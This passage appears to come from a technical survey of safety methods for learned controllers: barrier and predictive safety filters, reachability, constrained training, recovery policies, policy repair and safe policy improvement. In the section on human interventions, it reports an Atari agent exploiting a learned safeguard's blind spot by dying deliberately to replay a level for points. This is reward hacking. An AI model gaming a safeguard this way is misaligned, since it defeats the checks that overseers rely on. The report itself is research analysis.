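while the robot is approaching the wall. This is the margin that would remain after full braking. It requires knowing $b$, and a robot arm or a walking machine has no formula this simple. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, list the search for a valid function among the main obstacles to using the method, along with limits on the commands and uncertainty about the model. They describe higher-order barrier functions, which apply a similar condition to $\dot h + \alpha h$ so that the acceleration enters the calculation. Even then, limited brakes or motors can leave no command that satisfies the condition, and the quadratic program has no solution.

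Barrier filters also make the smallest correction to the current command without accounting for its later effects, so they can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is behind a wide wall, and the robot's policy always drives straight toward it. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) studies this problem formally.

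Other filters can also protect the machine while letting the mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters for driving mostly check for collisions, road-boundary violations and infeasible manoeuvres. It adds a check that each command leaves the vehicle able to complete its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### Predicting a safe continuation

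A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed backup manoeuvre with a search. At each step it looks for a sequence of $N$ commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends in a known safe set $\Omega_T$. Wabersich and Zeilinger write the problem, in its simplest form, as

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert$$

subject to $x_0 = x$, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)$, $x_i \in X$, $u_i \in U$ and $x_N \in \Omega_T$.

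Here $f$ is the model of the machine and $X$ is the set of states that break no rule. The machine carries out only $u_0$, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state. If the policy's proposal can be the first step of a safe plan, the filter passes it unchanged.

When the search finds no plan, the filter can fall back on the last plan it found, which still leads to $\Omega_T$ in the steps that remain. Once the machine reaches $\Omega_T$, a simpler controller can keep it there. With a perfect model, this keeps the machine safe indefinitely, although the filter plans only $N$ steps ahead.

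To use a predictive safety filter, engineers need a model, a safe set to aim for and a computer fast enough to solve the optimization problem at every step. They do not need a barrier function or a map of the whole safe set, which makes the method attractive for complex machines. It also copes better with rules that change during operation. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) notes that filters based on a precomputed safe set usually cannot recompute it fast enough when the rules change.

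A short horizon makes a predictive filter conservative. Suppose the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and $\Omega_T$ contains only states at rest. With a one-second horizon, every plan has to bring the robot to rest within a second, so the filter limits its speed to 0.5 metres per second, even in an empty hall. A four-second horizon raises this limit to 2 metres per second but requires more computing and a model that stays accurate for longer. Engineers can also make the filter less conservative by enlarging $\Omega_T$, which takes more analysis beforehand.

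When the model is uncertain, the filter has to leave a margin between its planned path and the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with each predicted step, so later parts of the plan have to stay farther from the limits. The two researchers tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting, and the initial data came only from near the bottom of the swing.

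If the errors exceed what the engineers allowed for, the machine may reach a state from which no plan exists. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimization problem that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Its solution steers the machine back toward states where the original filter works.

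### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set itself. It is the continuous counterpart of the safety game that produces a shield. Let $g(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is from failure, with negative values for failure states. In discrete time, the safety value of a state satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{x'} V(x') \right\},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the states that can follow $x$ under command $u$. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it always takes the best command and disturbances are always the worst possible. The safe set contains every state with $V(x) \ge 0$. In continuous time the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its usual name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

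The filter passes a command if every state that can follow has a value of at least zero. Otherwise it substitutes a safe command, such as the one with the highest value. An exact solution gives the most permissive filter possible. Oh and colleagues require such a filter for their theorem that filtering need not lower the best achievable return.

Exact solutions are rarely available because the standard numerical method stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a model with four state variables needs 100 million values. A drone's full state has twelve variables (position, orientation and the rate of change of each), so it would need $10^{24}$ values.

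Neural networks avoid the grid by learning an approximation of $V$. According to Oh and colleagues, this has extended reachability filters to walking robots, robotic manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. But if the network gives a slightly positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, the filter will let the machine enter it. The exact method's guarantee does not cover such errors, so the filter can now be wrong in the same way as the learned policy it was meant to correct. Engineers can add a positive buffer $\varepsilon$ and require $V(x) \ge \varepsilon$. This makes the filter more conservative everywhere, and it guarantees safety only if they can show that the network never overestimates by more than $\varepsilon$.

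### Chattering

A frozen policy that keeps steering toward a limit can make the machine oscillate, which control engineers call chattering. The filter moves the machine back from the limit, the policy's next command is then safe enough to be allowed, and the machine returns to the limit. With a Simplex filter, the command may jump between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

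Chattering can also make a filter unsafe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that engineers usually fit the model, and the bounds on its errors, to data without such rapid changes in the commands. A chattering machine may therefore behave in ways the model does not cover, and then the safety proof no longer applies.

They measured the problem on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone. With a standard predictive filter, the drone swung back and forth near the boundary by an average of 16.3 centimetres. The standard filter minimizes only the correction to the next command, so it can let the drone come very close to the limit and then correct sharply. The researchers changed the objective to include the next $M$ corrections:

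$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j \lVert \pi(x_j) - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(x_j)$ is the command the policy would propose in the predicted state $x_j$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that correction. With $M = 10$ the filter intervened earlier and more gently, and the swing fell to 3.6 centimetres. To predict the proposals, the filter runs the policy on the model of the drone. The policy can remain a black box, but the filter has to be able to query it, so it is no longer entirely independent of the policy.

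A simpler remedy is to penalize rapid changes of command, but this also smooths commands that were already safe, which may take away the agility that made the learned policy useful. Another is to latch the filter, so that it keeps control until a release condition holds. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Latching prevents rapid switching, but the filter overrides the policy for longer.

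Researchers disagree about whether barrier filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filters' smooth corrections eliminate chattering, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list barrier filters among those that can cause it. Both can be right, depending on $\alpha$ and how often the filter updates. If the filter updates continuously, the robot at the wall glides toward the line without oscillating. A real controller holds each command until its next update. With $\alpha = 20$ per second, the filter allows 1 metre per second when the robot is 5 centimetres short of the line. If it updates ten times a second, the robot travels 10 centimetres before the next correction and ends up 5 centimetres past the line. The filter then sends it back at 1 metre per second, and the cycle repeats. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and the same update rate, the robot approaches the line smoothly.

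These remedies all leave the policy unchanged. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) instead run the filter during training so that the policy can learn to stop issuing commands the filter has to correct.

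## Retraining the policy itself to take less risk

If a safety filter breaks, or the policy runs on a machine without one, every unsafe action the policy proposes reaches the motors. Cao and Borrelli (2026) point out in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that this is true even of a policy trained with a safeguard, because only the corrected actions are guaranteed to be safe.

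Frequent overrides can also reduce the policy's performance while the safeguard is running. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) showed this in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network trained on recordings of manual driving took a roundabout at 8 metres per second. When the researchers added a patch of road with no friction, the car skidded out of its lane and the network did not bring it back. A Simplex backup controller did, but the car's average speed fell to 7.1 metres per second and its lowest speed to 1.2. The backup controller also took 0.39 seconds on average to compute a command, which would be too slow for a real car that needed a new one every 0.03 seconds, as the simulated car did.

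Retraining can remove both problems if the policy stops proposing unsafe actions. However, engineers must then show that the new network is safe, whereas a shield's proof holds for any network. Because all of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, an update that fixes its behaviour in one situation may also change its behaviour in others.

### Training under a cost limit

The standard way to train for safety and reward together is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary kind. The policy's expected cost is

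$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among those with $J_c(\pi) \le d$. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, everything else costs 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, then $J_c$ is the probability of a crash. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Most algorithms turn the limit into a penalty through the Lagrangian,

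$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so existing algorithms can do it. The difference from a hand-set penalty is that training adjusts $\lambda$ itself:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare. Engineers can therefore state the limit in crashes per thousand flights instead of guessing how many points a crash should cost. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the final multiplier as the price of violating the constraint.

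Suppose the delivery drone's operator limits expected crashes to 3%. The table shows each route's expected return after subtracting $\lambda$ points per crash, in addition to the 20 points that a failed delivery already loses.

| λ | Short | Middle | Detour | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.82 | 11.40 | 10.00 | Short |
| 40 | 10.45 | 10.20 | 10.00 | Short |
| 47.7 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | Short and detour tie |
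| 60 | 9.27 | 9.60 | 10.00 | Detour |

No value of $\lambda$ makes the middle route the best. When $\lambda$ is below 47.7, training selects the short route, which crashes on 5.91% of flights, so $\lambda$ rises. When it is above 47.7, training selects the detour, which never crashes, so $\lambda$ falls. If training finds the best route at every update, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ balance when the drone takes the short route 50.8% of the time.

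This mixture is also the exact solution. A drone that flies the short route on 50.8% of trips and the detour on the rest crashes on $0.508 \times 5.91\% = 3\%$ of flights and has an expected return of 11.43, slightly more than the middle route's 11.40 at the same crash rate. Eitan Altman proved in 1999 that the best policy for a finite constrained problem may have to randomise in this way. With a small, known model, engineers can find the best policy directly by linear programming, because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state.

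The mixture meets the limit even though half its flights run nearly twice the permitted risk. A thousand flights produce 30 expected crashes either way, so an operator who only counts crashes has no reason to object. But if the operator promised each customer a risk of at most 3%, the mixture breaks that promise for half the parcels. The middle route is the best choice that keeps the promise, but no penalty will ever make the policy choose it. The operator has to impose the limit on each flight, for example by removing the short route from the list. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often leave constraints that must hold at every moment to an external mechanism such as a safety filter.

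Lowering the limit makes the policy more conservative by shifting flights to the detour.

| Limit on expected crashes | Flights on the short route | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 84.6% | 12.38 |
| 3% | 50.8% | 11.43 |
| 2% | 33.8% | 10.95 |
| 1% | 16.9% | 10.48 |
| 0% | 0% | 10.00 |

Each percentage point lowers return by about 0.48 points, which is the multiplier of 47.7 divided by 100. The cost limit is designed so that the policy loses only as much reward as the limit requires.

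The theory assumes that training solves the problem exactly, but a neural network satisfies the limit only approximately. The multiplier may still be oscillating when training stops, so the operator could end up with a drone that always takes the short route. Very low limits are also hard to enforce because the algorithm must estimate $J_c$ from crashes. If the true crash rate is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 flights contains no crash 37% of the time. The multiplier then falls even though the policy has not become safer.

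### Learned safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic gives a policy earlier warning than the crashes themselves. It is a network that estimates the chance of a future violation after an action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right],$$

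where $c_t$ is 1 if the state at time $t$ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ discounts distant violations. Where a probabilistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour after an action, this critic assumes that the controller carries on as it currently does. In the earlier example of a drone with a safe exit between two exposed cells, an accurate critic with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ would rate the first cell at 5.91% if the drone habitually ignored the exit, where the shield would rate it at 3%.

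Engineers can put the critic's estimate into the Lagrangian and train one policy both to earn reward and to avoid violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these aims then interfere with each other, so they train a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to minimise $Q_{\text{risk}}$. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Before training on the task, the researchers trained the critic on recorded examples of violations, some of which they produced by steering toward the nearest obstacle.

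The researchers compared Recovery RL with five methods that used penalties or Lagrangian training, on six simulated tasks. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method, mostly because it had fewer violations with a similar number of successes. The advantage depended on the kind of recovery policy. In the two tasks of pulling a block out from among others, a version that planned with a learned model did far better than one without. On a surgical research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times higher, though with only three runs per algorithm.

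The task policy keeps its skill because it never trains on a safety penalty, but it also doesn't become safe on its own, so engineers have to deploy it with the recovery policy and the critic. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the researchers record the result as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task. The method has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, when a violation happened, the critic had already detected the danger and the recovery policy was in control but failed to prevent it.

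### Repairing a policy from its overrides

The methods described so far train a policy from scratch. An operator with a finished policy usually wants to fix its failures without changing the rest of its behavior, and may no longer have the training data or the reward function. Zhou and colleagues designed their repair method for this situation. It needs access to the network's weights and a backup controller with at least an approximate model of the machine.

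The simplest method is to train the policy to imitate its backup controller's overrides. Engineers run the policy with the backup controller, record the action the machine took in each state, and train the network to reproduce those actions. They repeat this until the backup controller no longer intervenes. But the network also learns the backup controller's clumsy behavior.

The researchers therefore added a second stage, which looks for safe behaviour closer to the original policy's. It starts from the safe runs recorded in the first stage and adjusts their states and commands to reduce

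$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(x_t) - \pi_0(x_t) \rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the repaired policy $\pi_\theta$ and the original $\pi_0$, while keeping every state within the safety limits. The network then trains on the adjusted runs, and the process repeats. The original policy stands in for the missing reward function, on the assumption that it was good at the task.

The first test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast for a newly added speed limit. After copying the overrides, the policy kept to the limit but needed 89.3 steps. After the second stage, it still kept to the limit and needed only 84.9 steps, recovering four-fifths of the lost time.

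On the roundabout with the slippery patch, the results were as follows.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre | Steps to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 420 |
| Original with backup controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 454 |
| Repaired by copying overrides | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 440 |
| Repaired with minimal deviation | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 413 |

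Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The policy that had copied the overrides still steered inward where the patch had been, and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The policy repaired with minimal deviation stayed in its lane. This is a better test of whether a repair preserves skill, because the original policy already handled these conditions well.

The paper also offers a theorem about the cost of overrides. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the original policy is optimal, then overrides add at most

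$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_3 H(H-1)$$

to the expected cost of a run of $H$ steps, where $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three overrides. The researchers conclude that the loss can grow with the square of the run's length. The bound does not support this, because a run of $H$ steps cannot cost more than about $H$ in total. For 100 steps and $\epsilon_3 = 0.1$, the last term alone is 495, almost five times the worst possible loss. The measured slowdowns are better evidence that overrides are costly.

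No proof of safety carries over to the repaired network. The procedure accepts a policy after one batch of runs without an override, and in mountain car a batch was 20 runs. A policy that needed the backup controller on 14% of runs would pass this test about 5% of the time. Engineers can keep the backup controller in place, and it will override the repaired policy less often.

### Searching for failures and training them away

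Repair from overrides can fix only the failures that happen to occur. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) search for failures deliberately in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*. A trained policy may fail because the failures were too rare in training to affect its average return, or because conditions have changed since.

The search varies the conditions of a run, such as the starting position or the weight of a part, and computes a safety margin that is negative if the run breaks a rule. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far and tests next where the model predicts the greatest reduction in the margin. It also excludes regions where it has already found failures, to avoid finding the same one repeatedly. On cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, 200 tests found about 174 failures of a policy that had converged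 to a high reward. Some failures earned high rewards. For example, a simulated lunar lander scored more than 200 points for a smooth landing outside the permitted zone.

The correction begins by training a temporary policy to handle the failed runs. It starts just before the action that led to the violation and is penalized for breaking the rule. The original policy is then trained to shift toward the temporary policy's actions in those runs. This step uses proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered using the temporary policy as a shield but decided against it, because overriding the original policy would not teach it to find better ways around the danger.

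They compared the refined policy with three alternatives. The table gives the number of failures that the search found in each.

| Task | New policy trained with a penalty | Temporary policy alone | New policy trained with a penalty and the failed runs | Refined policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
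| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The pendulum result is unclear. According to the paper's text, the search found no failures in the refined policies, but the table lists 89 for this one. In the other three tasks, refinement did at least as well as training a new policy on the same failures, and it took a quarter to a third as many training steps. That count excludes the training of the original policy, which the operator already has. The original has to remain the starting point because the temporary policy, which had trained only on failures, failed in situations that the original had handled.

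The small updates are meant to preserve skill, but the main evidence that they do is a measure of how far the visited states moved, which does not translate directly into lost return. Retraining also does not guarantee safety, because the search can miss failures. This is especially likely where the safety margin changes abruptly, since the statistical model assumes that it varies smoothly.

*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extends the method to machines that work together. Correcting one machine can endanger another. For example, a robot might avoid a fire by stepping into its partner's path. The penalty therefore covers every rule at once, and the method updates the original policy with a correction only if the correction improves the combined score for reward and safety.

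They also dealt with failures where no safe route to the goal exists. If the first round of training does not fix a run, a second round drops the reward near the danger and teaches the machines to stop in a safe place. A third group of failures cannot be fixed by retraining because they begin outside the safe set, in states from which a violation is unavoidable.

| Task | Failures found | After the first round | After the second round |
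| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two walkers carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Three cars in a platoon | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Ant robot with separately controlled legs | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The ten remaining failures in the ant task all began in unrecoverable states. In the package task, some walkers learned to stand still and balance the load when walking on would have been unsafe, which is more cautious but leaves the package undelivered. Gangopadhyay and colleagues prove that a corrected run cannot earn more reward than the original if the original policy was optimal. They also prove that updates steadily improve safety if the penalty for each violation exceeds the reward available at that step. This second proof shows only that safety improves on the failures already found, and does not rule out others.

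### Alternating between skill and safety

Adding a penalty to the training objective leaves a small violation behind even when training works perfectly. Suppose a demonstration calls for a command of 1.5 where the limit is 1. A network that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - 1.5)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\ v - 1)^2$$

settles at $v = (1.5 + \lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$ this is 1.045, still over the limit. A larger penalty reduces the excess but requires smaller training steps, which slows learning.

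Cao and Borrelli avoid the compromise by alternating one training step toward the demonstrations with several toward the nearest safe commands, which a safety filter supplies. In the example, if the step toward the demonstrations moves the command from 1 to 1.05 and each safety step halves the excess over 1, five safety steps bring it back to 1.002. The filter is used only during training, so the finished network runs without it. The method trains a new policy by imitation, so engineers who still have a demonstrator can use it instead of repairing an existing policy.

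They tested it on a simulated racing car. The demonstrator was a planning program that drove fast but often left the track.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Demonstrator with a safety filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Network imitating the demonstrator | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Network imitating the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
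| Network trained with a penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Network trained by alternating | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Alternating removed most of the violations without reducing speed. Safe demonstrations were not enough by themselves, since the network that copied the filtered demonstrator still violated the limits in 6.7% of episodes. Raising the penalty to 100 times its best weight did not help either. The resulting network was slower and violated the limits in 20.7% of episodes.

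Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's commands converge to safe ones on the states used in training. The proof requires each safety step to change the commands mainly where they are unsafe. In racing, only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed correction, and most of each adjustment fell on states that needed none, so the proof does not explain the racing result. The gain came from the training data, because the demonstrator labelled states that the network itself had reached, and a network with early safety corrections reached more useful ones. An ordinary imitator trained from scratch on data from an alternating run violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for one trained on data from an ordinary run. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a safety filter as a fallback.

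### Learning from human interventions

All these methods need someone to write down what counts as unsafe. A human supervisor can instead show it by blocking unsafe actions during training. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked actions that would have led to a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The policy also received a penalty for each blocked action. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over the blocking.

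In *Pong* and *Space Invaders* the policy learned to play well without any catastrophes. In *Road Runner* the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker, the learned safeguard, had done much worse. The policy could collect more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a way to do this that the Blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learned safeguard can thus fail where the policy has the most to gain, because training for reward reinforces any profitable behaviour that the safeguard misses.

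The penalties did not make the policy safe without the Blocker. After it had mastered *Pong*, the policy still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. As the policy stopped experiencing catastrophes, further training eroded what it had learned about them, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers froze the network and had it always take its most probable action, but the Blocker was still needed while training continued.

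Human time is the main obstacle to using the method on harder tasks. The researchers estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a policy would take 110 days. The method is therefore cheapest for a reckless beginner and most expensive for a nearly safe policy, which is what an operator usually has after deployment.

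Later work moved to real robots and made fuller use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two earlier systems. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the human's correction need not be a good one. HIL-SERL also learns from the correction itself, storing it both as a demonstration and as ordinary experience. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that directly shape each update, arguing that imitating imperfect corrections weakens their effect. In *UniIntervene++*, a program that keeps learning alongside the policy decides when to intervene and what to do, with a human as backup.

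These systems keep training for reward, which protects task skill and lets the policy surpass the people who correct it. Whether the policy also becomes more cautious depends on why people intervene. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions in robot manipulation and found that people intervened when the robot's progress stalled. Such corrections teach a robot to get unstuck. To teach it caution, people would have to intervene when it is making good progress toward something dangerous.

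## Staying close to a policy that is already trusted

Shields, safety filters and retraining all need someone who can describe or recognise the danger, and for some tasks nobody can. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad policy could do harm for that long before anyone noticed.

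An operator may already have a policy that has run for years with an acceptable number of failures. Its record reflects every hazard it met, including hazards that nobody thought to model. If a drone has flown 1,000 times without a crash, its operator can be 95% confident that the risk of a crash is below 0.3% per flight, even without a model of the wind. A new policy that behaves almost the same way will meet almost the same hazards, so its risk should be similar.

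### How far a policy can move

A simple bound makes this precise. Suppose a run lasts $H$ steps, and in any state the two policies choose different actions with probability at most $d$. *OSIL* (2026) measures the difference between policies in this way. The new policy can fail where the old one would have succeeded only if they disagree at least once, and the chance of that is at most $Hd$. Therefore

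$$\text{risk of new policy} \le \text{risk of old policy} + Hd.$$

If the old policy crashes on 1% of ten-step flights and the new one chooses a different action on 0.1% of steps, the new policy crashes on at most 2% of those flights. For flights of 1,000 steps, the same formula gives a useless limit of 101%. The bound is loose because it assumes that every different action causes a crash.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, derived a finer bound that also counts what the new policy gains. They stated it for return, but it covers harm too if the reward is 1 for each step without harm. Their new policy is a mixture that follows a candidate policy with probability $m$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. Its performance $\eta$, the discounted reward scaled to lie between 0 and the maximum reward per step, satisfies

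$$\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta_{\text{old}} \ge \frac{m}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2m\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-m)}\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the candidate's average advantage, which is how much better its actions are on average than the old policy's in the states the old policy visits. The largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single state is $\varepsilon$. For small $m$, the gain grows in proportion to $m$ and the penalty in proportion to $m^2$. The penalty grows this way because $\mathbb{A}$ is correct for a single departure from the old policy and can be wrong only when a second departure follows, in a state the old policy might never have reached.

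A small enough step therefore always improves the policy if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, but the steps that guarantee improvement are tiny. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.1, Kakade and Langford recommend a step of $m = 0.0025$, which guarantees an improvement of 0.00125. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, takes many such steps. It has to try actions from starting states that the researchers choose, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with patients.

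### Improving on a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded data alone. The main danger, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains, is that the new policy may favour actions with few records, whose estimated values rest on extrapolation, and that the errors spread because the algorithm computes the value of each state from the states that follow it. Picking the action with the highest estimate also favours actions whose values are overestimated, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that approximation errors often mislead such updates.

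Suppose the delivery drone has a fourth route, a four-step shortcut through a canyon, where it crashes 40% of the time, though nobody knows this. In 100 flights, the trusted policy has taken the detour 60 times, the middle route 38 times with one crash, and the canyon twice without crashing. From this record, the canyon appears to return 16 points, the middle route 11.5 and the detour 10, so ordinary training will send every flight through the canyon.

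Laroche and colleagues prevent this with a copying rule. Engineers choose a minimum count $N_{\min}$. Wherever the data contain fewer examples than this of an action in a state, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the trusted policy $\pi_b$ did:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_{\min}.$$

The rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimate among those with enough examples. With $N_{\min} = 20$, the drone still flies through the canyon on 2% of flights and takes the middle route on the rest.

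| Policy | Canyon | Middle | Detour | True expected return | True chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted policy | 2% | 38% | 60% | 10.5 | 1.9% |
| Ordinary offline training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | 40% |
| Copying rule | 2% | 98% | 0% | 11.3 | 3.7% |

The copying rule avoids the disaster and raises return, but it nearly doubles the crash rate. Researchers call this field safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that return is unlikely to fall much below the trusted policy's. An operator who cares about crashes has to penalize them in the reward, and the right penalty is hard to choose.

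Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's return falls short of the trusted policy's by at most a margin that shrinks as $N_{\min}$ grows. The proof needs enormous counts. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the bound to give the number of examples required for each action in each state:

$$N_{\min} = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta},$$

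where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\zeta$ the permitted shortfall and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. Laroche and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 25 cells with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. For that grid, a shortfall of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 33 million examples of each action in each cell. They used minimum counts of around 5 to 20, so the evidence for the method at practical settings comes from experiments.

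On the grid, the trusted policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers trained policies on each of 100,000 generated datasets. Ordinary training improved on the trusted policy on average, but its worst 1% of results were catastrophic, sometimes even with large datasets, because the trusted policy had tried some actions only once or twice. A variant of the copying rule, which lets the new policy take a rare action less often but never more, beat the trusted policy even in its worst 1% of results, though this has not been proved to hold in general. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary training made the policy worse. The copying rule improved the average result and, when the minimum count was 8 or more, also improved the average of the worst 10% of results.

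Later work relaxed two of the rule's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) permits small changes in how often the policy takes poorly recorded actions, instead of none. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that the rule still works when operators have only the records and must estimate the policy that produced them.

### Conformal policy control

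All these methods have a setting that controls how close the new policy stays to the trusted one, such as a minimum count or a penalty on departures. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformal Policy Control* that no such setting corresponds directly to a failure rate, so engineers have to find the right value by trial and error, which means running policies of unknown risk. In the paper's method, the operator states the acceptable risk $\alpha$, and data from the trusted policy determine how far the new policy may depart from it.

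The method relies on the likelihood ratio $\pi_t(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, which compares how often the new policy $\pi_t$ and the trusted policy $\pi_0$ take action $a$ in situation $x$. Engineers can compute both probabilities even though they don't know in advance how the world will respond to an action. They can therefore estimate the new policy's risk without running it, by weighting each record of the trusted policy by the ratio.

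Suppose a trusted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the risky action fails 10% of the time. A new policy takes the risky action 70% of the time. In 1,000 records of the trusted policy, about 100 show the risky action and 10 show a failure. The new policy takes the risky action 7 times as often, so the 10 failures count as 70, and the new policy's estimated risk is 70 in 1,000, or 7%.

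To reduce this risk, the method caps the new policy's probabilities at $\beta$ times the trusted policy's and rescales them to sum to 1:

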